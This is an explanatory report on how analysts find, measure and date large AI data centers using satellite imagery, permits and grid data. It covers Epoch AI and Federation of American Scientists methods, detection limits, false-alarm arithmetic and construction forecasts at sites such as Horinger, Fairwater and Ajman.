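# Satellite imagery, grid data and power-plant construction as evidence of frontier AI clusters

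## What a large AI data center is and why outsiders look for one

Companies train and run the largest artificial-intelligence (AI) models in data centers that draw hundreds of megawatts of electricity, and a few of these draw as much as a city. People in other countries can observe signs of sites this large, including cleared land, rows of cooling equipment, substations, sometimes a dedicated power plant, and a rise in electricity demand. Analysts use these signs to find AI data centers abroad, above all in China, and to estimate their power and computing capacity.

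An AI data center is one or more nearby buildings that house chips specialised for AI, along with their power and cooling equipment. The research organisation Epoch AI, which maintains a public database of such sites, groups buildings together when they have the same hardware owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, less than 10 km apart. The buildings need not share a network. A training cluster is a set of AI chips networked closely enough to train one model together. It may occupy part of a data center, a whole one, or several. The distinction matters because analysts can see buildings in a satellite image but have to infer how the chips are networked.

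The biggest known sites are American. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts (MW) for its computing equipment. Colossus 2 followed with 946 MW and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, with 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

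### Inside the buildings

The computing equipment stands in racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall that each cover about half a square metre of floor. A standard AI rack from the chip designer Nvidia holds 72 chips and uses more than 100 kilowatts, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. That is about ten times what a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses. Fans cannot remove that much heat from so small a space, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes its heat to water, which carries it out of the computer rooms.

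Operators mostly release the heat outdoors through either air-cooled chillers or cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller is a refrigeration machine with rows of small fans on top. A cooling tower has a few large fans and evaporates water, usually alongside indoor chillers. Near the buildings there is also a substation, where transformers lower the grid voltage, and usually rows of diesel generators for power cuts. Some sites also have gas turbines that supply them directly instead of through the public grid, which is called behind-the-meter generation.

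Training needs so many chips because it needs so much arithmetic. xAI trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, would take about 8,000 years to do that many at its theoretical top speed. A cluster of 100,000 would take about a month at that speed, and longer in practice because chips run well below it. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year.

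Developers put the chips in one place because they exchange so much data during training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Developers split the training text among groups of chips, each with its own copy of the model, and after each step the groups pool their corrections to keep the copies identical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate the resulting traffic for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. At 16 bits per parameter, one full set of corrections is about 810 gigabytes. Each group of 128 chips would have to send and receive such a set every 6.2 seconds, or about 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. The training text for each group amounts to only about 45 kilobytes a second.

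Links that fast are much easier to build within a campus than between cities. A single site also needs only one round of regulatory approval and has fewer network connections that can fail. Companies can still train a model across several data centers, as Google did with its Gemini models, and researchers keep finding ways to reduce the traffic this requires. But companies are still building bigger single sites. By Epoch AI's count, the record for computing capacity in one data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

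### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

IT power is the electrical power, in megawatts, that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and other overhead. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is the facility's total power capacity divided by its IT power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for the site. The PUE that companies publish is based on average energy use over some period, and tends to be slightly lower because cooling draws the most power on hot days.

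Computing capacity has its own unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e): the number of H100 chips with the same peak performance. The yardstick is 1.979 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The conversions are:

- IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14
- Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE
- H100e = peak operations per second ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

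Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, including the servers that house them. Multiplying by the factor of 1.14, which covers network switches and other equipment outside the servers, gives 148 MW of IT power. A peak PUE of 1.4 brings the whole facility to about 207 MW. Its computing capacity is 100,000 H100e by definition.

Converting megawatts to H100e requires knowing which chips the site uses. The 100,000 H100s in the example provide about 675 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) puts a Nebraska site at 199,000 H100e on 237 MW, or about 840 per megawatt. It projects 904,000 H100e on 395 MW for late 2028, or nearly 2,300 per megawatt. An analyst who got the power exactly right could still miss the computing capacity by a factor of two or three. Analysts who don't know the number of chips can estimate IT power from the type and number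 of cooling units outside.

These are all capacities. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity, Epoch AI estimates, because of idle time and maintenance.

### Where the heat goes

Almost all the electricity that enters a data center leaves it as heat. Chips do no mechanical work on the outside world, the building stores very little energy, and the light leaving through optical fibres carries a negligible amount. A site that draws 100 MW therefore has to get rid of about 100 MW of heat.

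Suppose it does so over two hectares, or 20,000 square metres:

100,000,000 W ÷ 20,000 m² = 5,000 W/m²

Full sunlight delivers about 1,000 watts per square metre, so this is five times as much, day and night. A black surface would have to be at roughly 270 °C to radiate that much heat. Operators have to move air or evaporate water instead. Removing 100 MW with air that warms by 10 °C takes around 8,000 cubic metres of air every second, so the cooling equipment sits outdoors or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it.

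The heat a data center gives off per square metre depends heavily on where one draws the boundary. Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has a published capacity of 300 MW. Epoch AI measured its main building at 0.07 square kilometres and the whole site, with the adjacent substations, at 0.39. The heat comes to about 4,300 watts per square metre over the building but under 800 over the site. Abilene covers 3.5 square kilometres and averages only around 300 watts per square metre. It therefore makes more sense to look for the cooling equipment, where the heat is concentrated, than for a campus that is warm all over.

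### What satellites can record

Optical imagery, also called electro-optical imagery, records reflected sunlight in visible and near-infrared wavelengths and looks like an ordinary photograph taken from above. Thermal infrared sensors record the heat that surfaces emit. Radar satellites send out microwaves and record the echo. Resolution is the width of ground covered by one image pixel.

| Sensor and resolution | What it can resolve | How often it returns | What blocks it |
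| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentinel-2, free optical, 10 m | Cleared land, roads, large buildings, finished roofs | About every 5 days | Cloud, smoke, darkness |
| Commercial optical, 30–50 cm | Substations, generators, cooling towers; the fans on a chiller only at about 30 cm or finer | Up to daily when a customer orders images; archives can have long gaps | Cloud, smoke, darkness |
| Thermal infrared, 3.5 m (HotSat-2) to 100 m (Landsat) | Warm roofs and equipment, by day or night; at 100 m only large warm areas | Landsat about every 8 days; commercial satellites to order | Cloud |
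| Radar, from under 1 m to about 20 m | Building outlines, metal structures, changes in the ground | Free Sentinel-1 every 6 to 12 days; commercial satellites to order | Not cloud or darkness, but tall structures can hide what stands behind them |

Most public work relies on optical sensors. Sentinel-2 images are good enough to track earthworks and roofs, and analysts then buy sharper images of the sites that interest them. Those images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, so searching a whole country at high resolution is expensive.

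Thermal imaging is less suited to finding data centers than their heat output suggests, because a thermal sensor records the temperature of surfaces and most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapour. The Federation of American Scientists expects HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, to show useful heat signatures from roofs, chillers and substations, but it leaves the testing of thermal and radar imagery to future research.

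### What analysts want to know about a site

Outsiders want to know where a data center is, how large it is, when it will run, and who will use it for what. Epoch AI can answer most of these questions for the Omaha site. The location is public. Epoch AI estimates the size from images of cooling equipment, regulatory filings and what is known about Google's chips. The site is already operating, and the same evidence supports a forecast of its growth to 2028. Google owns the chips, and Epoch AI lists the user as "Google DeepMind (speculative)".

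Even at a well-documented American site, outsiders must partly guess who uses the computers and for what. Ownership is a poor guide to use, because AI developers rent capacity from one another and from cloud companies, often on secret terms. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and a competitor, Anthropic, as its user. A large site also does not imply a large training run, because operators can divide a data center among customers or use it to answer users' requests instead of training models.

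The researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that the number of chips in a data center, their type and their power consumption are all hard to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that no optical satellite can see a chip indoors, but defends imagery as a way to check construction and make broad estimates of capacity. Both leave the question of how a data center is used to other kinds of evidence.

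### Who is asking

Intelligence services have an interest in large data centers because computing capacity limits what a rival can train. Most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, so someone who spots the earthworks may learn of new capacity well before it runs. The warning can be much shorter, since xAI reportedly built Colossus 1 in 122 days. The Federation of American Scientists recommends that policymakers use imagery for competition analysis and forecasting, particularly for less transparent countries such as China, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

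The other group is researchers who design international agreements to limit or regulate advanced AI. States are unlikely to accept limits unless they can check that others comply. Nuclear safeguards are a precedent, since the International Atomic Energy Agency uses satellite imagery to evaluate what states tell it and to plan inspections.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) describe ten ways to detect unauthorised training or data centers. They class remote sensing and energy monitoring as "national technical means", an arms-control term for methods that a state can use without the other side's consent. They find infrared imaging particularly promising because the heat from large numbers of chips is hard to mask. They also suggest estimating a site's computation from the power it receives, though they accept that this may catch only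 large violations.

Scher and Thiergart also list visual satellites, infrared satellites and analysis of the power grid, and think states could have both kinds of satellite monitoring in place within a year. But they would rather track chips from the factory onwards. They argue that images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from other data centers, and that a state could divide a forbidden training run among, say, twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. A site of that size needs only about 6 MW.

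In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose six independent layers of verification, one of which is national intelligence work. They put satellite imagery outside all six, among fifteen supplementary mechanisms that they consider too limited or too easy to circumvent. The layers include power measurement, but through sensors installed inside known data centers rather than on the public grid. They still see some value in satellites, because evading them can expose a state in other ways. A state that hides a data center underwater, for example, may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build one, and people at that company can talk.

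Much of this disagreement depends on whether a violation requires a large site. If it does, satellites and grid data are a strong check that needs nobody's permission. If many small sites would be enough, tracking chips probably works better, though it works best for chips that haven't been made yet. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that six included satellite surveillance and five included monitoring of power consumption. They point out that if new chips were fully controlled, detection would only have to find the hidden chips that already existed when an agreement began. If those chips aren't found, inspectors can monitor only the capacity that states declare.

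## Finding candidate sites in satellite images

Analysts usually know roughly where to look before they open a satellite image. Epoch AI takes its leads from company announcements, news reports, commercial databases, social media posts and its own earlier catalogue of AI clusters. That catalogue already included the Stargate site in Abilene, for example, and the data firm Aterio reported a site called Goodnight. Data centers also need many specialised components besides chips, and Baker and colleagues suggest that the public statements and private paperwork of those components' suppliers could help expose hidden sites.

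Without a lead, the area to search is enormous. At the lowest price that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, about $15 per square kilometre, one sharp image of all of China would cost roughly $144 million, and someone would then have to search it. When the mapping company Development Seed searched whole countries for high-voltage pylons for the World Bank, it had to handle tens of millions of images per country, because pylons only become recognisable at about half a metre per pixel.

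### From a news report to a building

Epoch AI's discovery of an Amazon site in Mississippi is a good example of the usual procedure. The New York Times alerted its researchers to Amazon data centers in the state, and they read that some were in Madison County. The county covers about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly one five-thousandth of the United States. From there they took three steps:

1. They looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth until they came to a big patch of freshly cleared land.
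2. They zoomed in and found buildings that could be data centers.
3. They compared these with an Amazon data center in Indiana that they had identified earlier. The buildings matched, so they recorded a new Amazon site.

Cleared land is worth looking for because it shows up even in coarse images. One square kilometre of bare earth fills 10,000 pixels of a free Sentinel-2 image. Google Earth has sharper pictures, but they may be older. Once the researchers have a location, they buy sharp images from the archives of companies such as Vantor and Airbus, or pay for a satellite to take new ones.

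If the images turn up nothing, Epoch AI uses AI tools to search for documents, which often give a more precise address. Permits are especially useful. An American data center normally needs an air-quality permit because its backup diesel generators pollute the air, and the application may include blueprints, the owner's name and the number of buildings planned. How much is available depends on the local government, and some put no permits online. The rules vary even more between countries.

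Searching for one site can also reveal others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, the researchers came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites.

The Madison County identification relied on the news report as much as on the images. The researchers already knew that Amazon was somewhere in the county, so they only had to decide which buildings were Amazon's. They also had a known Amazon building for comparison and very sharp pictures from Vexcel, a company that photographs the ground from aircraft. A state can refuse to let such aircraft in, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out, so an analyst studying China would have to make the same comparison with satellite images at about 30 cm resolution.

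A street address may not be enough to confirm a data center's location. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) describes checking listed sites against aerial and satellite images with detail down to 3 cm, to see whether each map point fell on a building that could reasonably be a large data center. The address sometimes belongs to a different building on the same campus. The image may also be older than the data center and show an empty field instead.

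### Telling a data center from a warehouse

From above, data halls and distribution warehouses both look like big boxes with flat, often white roofs. Epoch AI uses three features together to distinguish AI data centers from warehouses and factories.

| Feature | What it looks like from above | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooling equipment | Rectangular units with fans on top, around the building or on its roof; the fans can look like dark holes | Hospitals, hotels and offices have smaller versions; a few data centers show none |
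| Backup generators | Thin, pale boxes without fans, in a regular row beside the building, sometimes with exhaust stacks | In a blurred image they resemble shipping containers |
| Substation | In the United States, an open grey lot with transformers, steel frames and cables | It may serve a neighbouring site; in China it often has a roof |

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a building is probably a warehouse if its edges are lined with trucks and loading bays and there is no other equipment.

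Analysts pay the most attention to cooling equipment, partly because they can later use it to estimate a site's power. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, explained in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that the team often has little other information about power. But Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, and Epoch AI says such a building can still hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. An analyst who looked only for fans would miss it. Analysts can instead compare a building with known Amazon data centers or look for generators, which are plainly visible in an October 2025 image of the Madison County site. Epoch AI expects buildings without external cooling to become less viable as chips are packed more densely.

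Comparison works less well when a company changes its designs. Meta's Prometheus combines weatherproof tents, rented space in other companies' data centers, and Meta's own traditional buildings. Someone who knew only the traditional buildings could easily overlook the tents.

Substations are harder to recognise in China, where operators often put them inside plain rectangular buildings, so the analyst has to look for the cables coming out. The Federation of American Scientists also describes indoor substations in the United Arab Emirates, and gives compact gas-insulated equipment, protection from the heat and noise reduction as possible reasons. It drew most of its visual guidelines from American sites and warns that the features vary between companies and countries. In China, an analyst can still use the cooling units and generators, but should give less weight to not seeing a substation.

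All three features are also common at large data centers that have nothing to do with AI, so they are good evidence that a site is not a warehouse but much weaker evidence that it is not an ordinary cloud data center. Scher and Thiergart expect cooling at AI sites to look somewhat distinctive, because some of the newest chips need liquid cooling, but they think a state could hide the difference fairly easily.

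### How small a site can satellites find?

People have tried to automate the search for at least a decade. In a South Dakota State University thesis, *Identifying Data Centers from Satellite Imagery*, Buskirk (2016) trained support vector machines, a standard method for classifying examples. An evolutionary algorithm chose their settings by trying variations and keeping the most accurate ones.

The most relevant recent attempt is Data Center Classifier, a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer put on GitHub in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in the available sample and missed all four below that, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. They do not say how the program was designed, what images it was trained on, how many sites above 10 MW were in the sample, or how often it mistook other buildings for data centers.

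These gaps limit what anyone can conclude. If the sample had ten large sites and the program found all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). With fifty out of fifty, the limit would be about 6%. The result for small sites is just as uncertain, since a program that finds half of them would miss four out of four about 6% of the time. Because the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range or slightly above it.

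Koopmanschap and Barten put the smallest site that can practically be found in satellite images at about 10 MW, which they equate with 10,000 H100s. Their main reason is that sites of this size commonly use cooling towers or large water-cooled chiller plants, which only make economic sense above 5 to 10 MW. The computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. A row of large towers beside such a small building is unusual, since 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

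At 1 MW, the cooling equipment is more likely to be a few air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket. At 100 kW, the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container whose cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning. About 43% of American commercial buildings have packaged air conditioners of that kind, so an analyst can't use them to identify a cluster.

The physical argument is sound, but it doesn't sharply separate data centers from other buildings. The United States has more than five million smaller commercial buildings, and 3% of them, well over 100,000, have a cooling tower. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the tall arrays on the ground at a data center look different from the smaller rooftop units on some commercial buildings, but an analyst still has to tell the two apart in every case. Many large AI sites also have no cooling towers. At Abilene, the buildings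 use air-cooled chillers with 24 fans each, and an analyst can recognize the buildings by the number of chillers.

Koopmanschap and Barten warn that their 10 MW figure rests on a single piece of open research. They argue that it shows detection is possible at that size, but not that smaller sites are undetectable. A more thorough search might find them, and intelligence agencies may have better methods than those published. The Federation of American Scientists is more cautious about small sites and confines its guidance mainly to those of at least 50 to 100 MW, because smaller data centers may occupy existing buildings in cities or business parks.

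The difference between these floors matters a great deal if a developer can split training across sites, but hardly at all for training on one site, since frontier clusters are far above both. The 5,000-chip sites that Scher and Thiergart worry about would draw about 6 MW each, in the range where Clymer's sample has no data. Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW and only 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW. A lower floor would add many more sites to check, and each would be harder to recognise.

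### Why a small error rate produces so many false alarms

A program that recognises every large data center could still be useless for searching a country. Large data centers are so rare among large buildings that even a small rate of mistakes produces far more false alarms than discoveries. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. The share of flagged buildings that are real sites is:

Share real = (T × d) ÷ (T × d + N × f)

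Here T is the number of real sites, and d is the fraction of them that the program detects. N is the number of other buildings it examines, and f is the false-positive rate, the fraction of those buildings that it flags.

Suppose a country has 200 AI data centers above 10 MW and a million other large buildings, and the program detects all 200. These numbers and the error rates below are illustrative.

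| False-positive rate (assumed) | False alarms | Real sites flagged | Share of flags that are real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 50,000 | 200 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 200 | 17% |
| 0.02% | 200 | 200 | 50% |

If Clymer's program wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary buildings, which would be a respectable error rate for many image classifiers, 98 of every 100 buildings it flagged would be false positives. For even half of its flags to be correct, it could wrongly flag only one ordinary building in 5,000. The program's actual false-positive rate is the biggest gap in what is known about it, because without that rate nobody can tell which row of the table applies.

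A tip helps by reducing the number of buildings the program has to check. Suppose a news report points to a county with one AI data center and 500 other large buildings. The same program, with its 1% error rate, would flag about five of those buildings by mistake along with the real site, and an analyst can look at all six in an afternoon.

Without a tip, an analyst could still narrow the search, for example by using free images to pick out buildings that went up in the last three years. If there were 50,000 of those, including all 200 AI sites, a 1% error rate would give 500 false alarms, and 29% of the flags would be real. But the search would miss any cluster that moved into an older building.

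Checking the flagged buildings in sharper images also helps. If an analyst examined all 10,200 buildings flagged at the 1% rate, recognised every real site and wrongly accepted 2% of the false alarms, 200 real sites and 200 mistakes would remain. At $500 an image, near the low end of what the Federation of American Scientists says buyers pay, the images would cost about $5 million. The real error rate would probably be higher than 2%, because the buildings that fooled the program would tend to be the ones that look most like data centers.

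Other global searches have had the same difficulty. *Global Renewables Watch* (2025), a satellite map of the world's solar and wind installations, lists filtering out false positives among the substantial burdens of such work. It also cites an earlier map of solar installations that used 550 terabytes of imagery, a million CPU-hours and 20,000 GPU-hours. Solar farms are probably easier to find than data centers, because their panels are outdoors and look much the same everywhere.

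Finding a data center doesn't establish whether it is used for AI. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) presents a worldwide inventory of 9,946 data centers, compiled from 14,939 web pages. A separate search for public evidence of AI use found 451 candidate observations, of which 181 met the criteria for an AI-specific or AI-optimised site. That is under 2% of the inventory. The true number of AI sites must be higher, and the study leaves the remaining data centers unresolved instead of counting them as non-AI. For most known data centers, public documents don't show whether they do AI work.

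### Searching without a tip

Heim and Pilz doubted that images could reveal a site's power, chip type or number of chips. These doubts concern measuring a site more than finding it. The doubt about power now looks too strong for large sites with visible cooling. Epoch AI's analysis of its own method suggests that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. Heim and Pilz were right about chip type, which Epoch AI usually infers from the owner's known purchases and the date the site opened. The number of chips also remains uncertain, because it depends on both power and chip type.

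In reply, the Federation of American Scientists defends using satellite imagery to check construction and estimate capacity, but both require a known site. It calls optical imagery "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch", because recent images are hard to obtain and the buildings may be too generic to recognise.

One of its examples supports this. In May 2024, the future site of the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates had two fenced construction yards and some white storage units. The developer, Khazna, didn't announce the project until October. An analyst couldn't have known from the May image that a 100 MW data center was coming, and a search for cleared land would have found many similar places. A data center is much easier to recognize once its cooling equipment is visible, but by then most of the early warning is lost.

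This conflicts less than it seems to with Koopmanschap and Barten's claim that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 MW. Their evidence is a detection rate, which measures whether a program recognises a data center when it is given one. The Federation is asking whether anyone could find that data center in a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend satellites as a first filter, supported by other evidence, and Baker and colleagues likewise think images would work best together with inspections of suspect sites. Inspectors could visit a few dozen sites but not ten thousand, so the list of suspect sites would have to be short.

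The Federation also describes automated detection as "primarily conceptual" for now, since it would need a great deal of training imagery and a model that can distinguish data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's program is past the conceptual stage, but it would need testing on a large, realistic mix of buildings before anyone could rely on it for a national search. An intelligence service could have the resources for both the test and the search, while independent research groups still rely mainly on tips to find candidate sites.

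Epoch AI acknowledges that it can miss data centers because it relies on tips to find them. Some are so obscure that no news report, rumour or database mentions them, and the many data centers below 100 MW could together hold a significant amount of computing capacity. An owner who wanted to keep a site secret would also try to prevent the announcements and permits that normally start the search. Epoch's catalogue is therefore much stronger evidence that the sites it lists exist than that there are no others.

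## Dating construction and the start of operation

Once analysts have found a site, they can follow its construction in successive images and estimate when it will start running. The Federation of American Scientists divides construction into eight stages, ending with commissioning, the testing before computers go into service.

| Stage | What it looks like from above | Can free 10 m images date it? |
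| --- | --- | --- |
| Site clearing | Bare earth, fenced yards | Yes |
| Laying out the data halls | Outlines on the ground, internal roads | Partly |
| Foundations | A dark base layer, then pale concrete | Partly |
| Steel frame | A thin metal grid | Rarely |
| Roof | A large, even, often white surface | Yes |
| Cladding | Walls, visible only at an angle | No |
| Cooling and substations | Rows of units, transformers, cables | No |
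| Commissioning | Turning fans, vapour, heat | No |

Epoch AI uses free Sentinel-2 images to date land clearing, new buildings and finished roofs. Low-resolution images arrive about every three days, but Epoch AI describes high-resolution coverage as sporadic. An analyst might therefore be able to date the start of clearing to within a week, but the arrival of the chillers only to a season.

Construction is also the only time when satellite images can show the inside of the building. The Federation suggests that the layout of the foundations could reveal how many rows of racks a hall will hold.

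Builders don't always finish the roof before installing cooling equipment. At a campus that the company VNET is building in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, five buildings had chillers in February 2025 but none had a finished roof. This affects forecasts that count from the roof's completion. For American sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, to allow for fitting out the interior and installing racks and networks. If cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, it postpones the date. For Ulanqab, it instead counts three months from the completion of the whole structure.

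### Forecasting when capacity will arrive

The simplest forecast takes the last stage that an analyst has seen and adds the time that similar projects needed from there. SynMax, a company that sells satellite monitoring of energy projects, records when crews clear the land and when the first structure goes up. It then calculates a range of likely opening dates from past projects. The examples in SynMax's *You Knew Before the Financial Times Did* make it possible to work out the intervals behind its median forecasts:

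- Median opening date = first structure + 413 days
- If there is no structure yet: median opening date = land clearing + 639 days

The first interval is exactly the same in all three examples that have a structure. The second comes from a single site.

Epoch AI's dated histories of three campuses give a rough test of the second rule: *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Huawei Horinger*. The VNET and Huawei campuses are both in Inner Mongolia, with Huawei's near Hohhot.

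| Building | Clearing | Running by | Months taken | Compared with the 639-day rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fairwater 1 (US) | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | 12 months later |
| Ulanqab 1 (China) | March 2024 | July 2025 | 15 | 6 months earlier |
| Ulanqab 2 (China) | March 2024 | November 2025 | 19 | 2 months earlier |
| Horinger 1 (China) | October 2023 | June 2025 | 20 | 1 month earlier |
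| Horinger 4 (China) | October 2023 | May 2026 | 31 | 10 months later |
| Horinger 5 (China) | October 2023 | August 2026 | 34 | 13 months later |

The rule can evidently be off by a year in one direction and half a year in the other. Part of the error at Horinger comes from the starting point, because crews cleared all three zones at once and then put up the buildings one at a time. The date of the first structure would be a better starting point for the later buildings. The Ulanqab dates are estimates that include the three-month allowance. Epoch AI describes Ulanqab's eastern buildings as taking roughly a year each, but its dates give 15 and 19 months for the first two. It expects the western buildings to take about two years.

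Six buildings are too few to show whether China builds faster than the United States, and American build times also vary widely. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power.

Construction times also seem to be getting shorter. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) covers 138 American projects due in 2025 and finds that the median build was five months faster than its older baseline. Large campuses often finished as quickly as small ones, whereas Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* had estimated one to two years for a $3 billion data center and two to three years for one costing $10 billion or more. SynMax's medians exclude Meta's unusually fast tents and all extreme delays, so some projects will probably take far longer.

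Epoch AI's forecast of February 2028 for Horinger's sixth building is based on the average of two precedents. Earlier buildings at Horinger took about two years from the start of shell construction to nearly full operation, while a similar Huawei building in Wuhu took an estimated 550 days. Using only the Wuhu precedent would move the date to about November 2027, and using only the Horinger one would move it to May 2028.

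Analysts forecast capacity by estimating an opening date for each building and adding up the megawatts. At Fairwater, Epoch AI counts 369 MW of IT power from the first building in April 2026 and expects a total of 737 MW when the second opens in February 2027. The other nine buildings would bring the total to 2,263 MW in May 2028. This forecast puts two-thirds of the final capacity on a single assumed date, two years after crews were grading the land, but the nine buildings will probably open one after another.

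### Announced dates and satellite images at Ajman

When Khazna announced the Ajman data center on 15 October 2024, it said the project had broken ground. The Federation of American Scientists found this accurate. A free Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site, with a dark line across it. A sharper image from November shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

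The next announcement was less accurate. On 21 April 2025, Khazna reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image taken 18 days earlier, on 3 April, shows unfinished foundations and bare ground across much of the eastern side. Images taken after the announcement are stronger evidence. In late May and early June, crews were still laying what look like concrete slabs. On 22 August the steel frame was only nearing completion, and part of the foundation at the eastern end was still exposed. The Federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures".

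Khazna also changed the opening date. In October 2024 it promised operation by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it gave December 2026 for the "initial project phase", a date the Federation considers much more realistic. On 13 November 2025 the roof still looked unfinished. Even if crews had completed it that day, Epoch AI's 150-day allowance would put the opening in mid-April 2026 at the earliest. Anyone relying on the original announcement would have counted Ajman's 100 MW at least six months too early.

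### How many projects run late

SynMax has made the same kind of comparison across the United States. In April 2026 the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that about 40% of the American data-center projects due that year were at risk of delay. According to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*, major projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months.

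Oracle is to equip a ten-building, 1.4-gigawatt campus for OpenAI in Shackelford County, Texas. The campus was due in the second half of 2026. Images from early April showed that crews had cleared six plots but started building on only one. SynMax thought that building might be ready by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At another OpenAI-linked site, in Milam County, Texas, only one building was under construction.

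OpenAI, Oracle and the developer SB Energy denied that their projects were late. Their statements gave no completion dates, which makes the denials hard to check. SynMax points out that companies often move their target dates quietly, so a project can be on its current schedule but well behind its original one.

The 40% figure is a forecast. At SynMax's median interval of 413 days, a building due on 30 June 2026 would be more than three months late if its first structure went up after mid-August 2025, but a faster builder could still finish on time. SynMax also sells this analysis to investors, and its article gives no error rate for earlier forecasts.

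The evidence is stronger for the broader conclusion that announcements overstate how much capacity will open in a given year. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that the data firm Sightline Climate found up to 11 gigawatts of capacity due worldwide in 2026 that showed no sign of construction in February. Data centers typically take 12 to 18 months to build, so little of that could open on time. SynMax counted nearly 600 American projects, totaling more than 30 gigawatts, that were originally due to open in 2026. By April it expected about 200 projects and 10 gigawatts to open that year, roughly a third of the announced capacity.

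Images can show that work has stopped without showing why. Microsoft paused early work on a 900-acre part of its Fairwater campus in January 2025, restarted it and then paused again. WPR's *Microsoft pauses construction on parts of Mount Pleasant site again* reports that the company gave no reason for the second pause. Epoch AI took the January pause as a sign that the second phase would take longer than planned. But by May 2026, crews had regraded the land for a new design with nine buildings. Epoch AI now expects the second phase to provide most of the site's capacity, so an analyst who had ruled it out in 2025 would have greatly underestimated the site.

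### Telling a working data center from an empty shell

A data center can look finished from above months before it starts operating. The cooling equipment and generators at Fairwater's first building looked complete in September 2025, almost seven months before Microsoft announced that the site was going live. The start date also depends on the definition of "operational", since some companies count from the first power draw and others from the day the computers come online. Epoch AI uses Microsoft's April 2026 announcement, but Oladimeji (2026) reported that the company did not confirm the data center was officially operational until 23 June.

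Epoch AI had no such announcements for most of Huawei's buildings at Horinger, so it looked for physical signs. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) first required a building to look complete, with its cooling, generators and car parks in place and no construction under way, and then looked for evidence that the cooling was running.

One sign of operation is white vapour above a cooling tower. The tower releases warm, damp air, and in cold weather some of the water condenses into a visible plume. On a warm, dry day, a working tower may produce no visible plume. In an image from 5 March 2026, Building 1 appeared to have vapour above some of its towers and Building 4 had none. Building 4 also still had a crane over it, so Epoch AI concluded that it wasn't yet running at full capacity.

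Coloured "ghosts" on the fans are another sign of operation. Many satellite cameras record red, green and blue light a fraction of a second apart, so a spinning blade is in a different position in each colour and leaves coloured smears in the combined image. Ghosts don't depend on cold weather, but the image must be sharp enough to resolve the fan.

Epoch AI saw ghosts at three of Horinger's buildings. Each began operating at some point between two images:

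| Building | Earlier image | First image with fan ghosts | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 24 February 2025: structure complete | 11 June 2025 | 107 days |
| 4 | 5 March 2026: no vapour, crane present | 12 May 2026 | 68 days |
| 5 | 12 May 2026: nearly complete | 18 August 2026 | 98 days |

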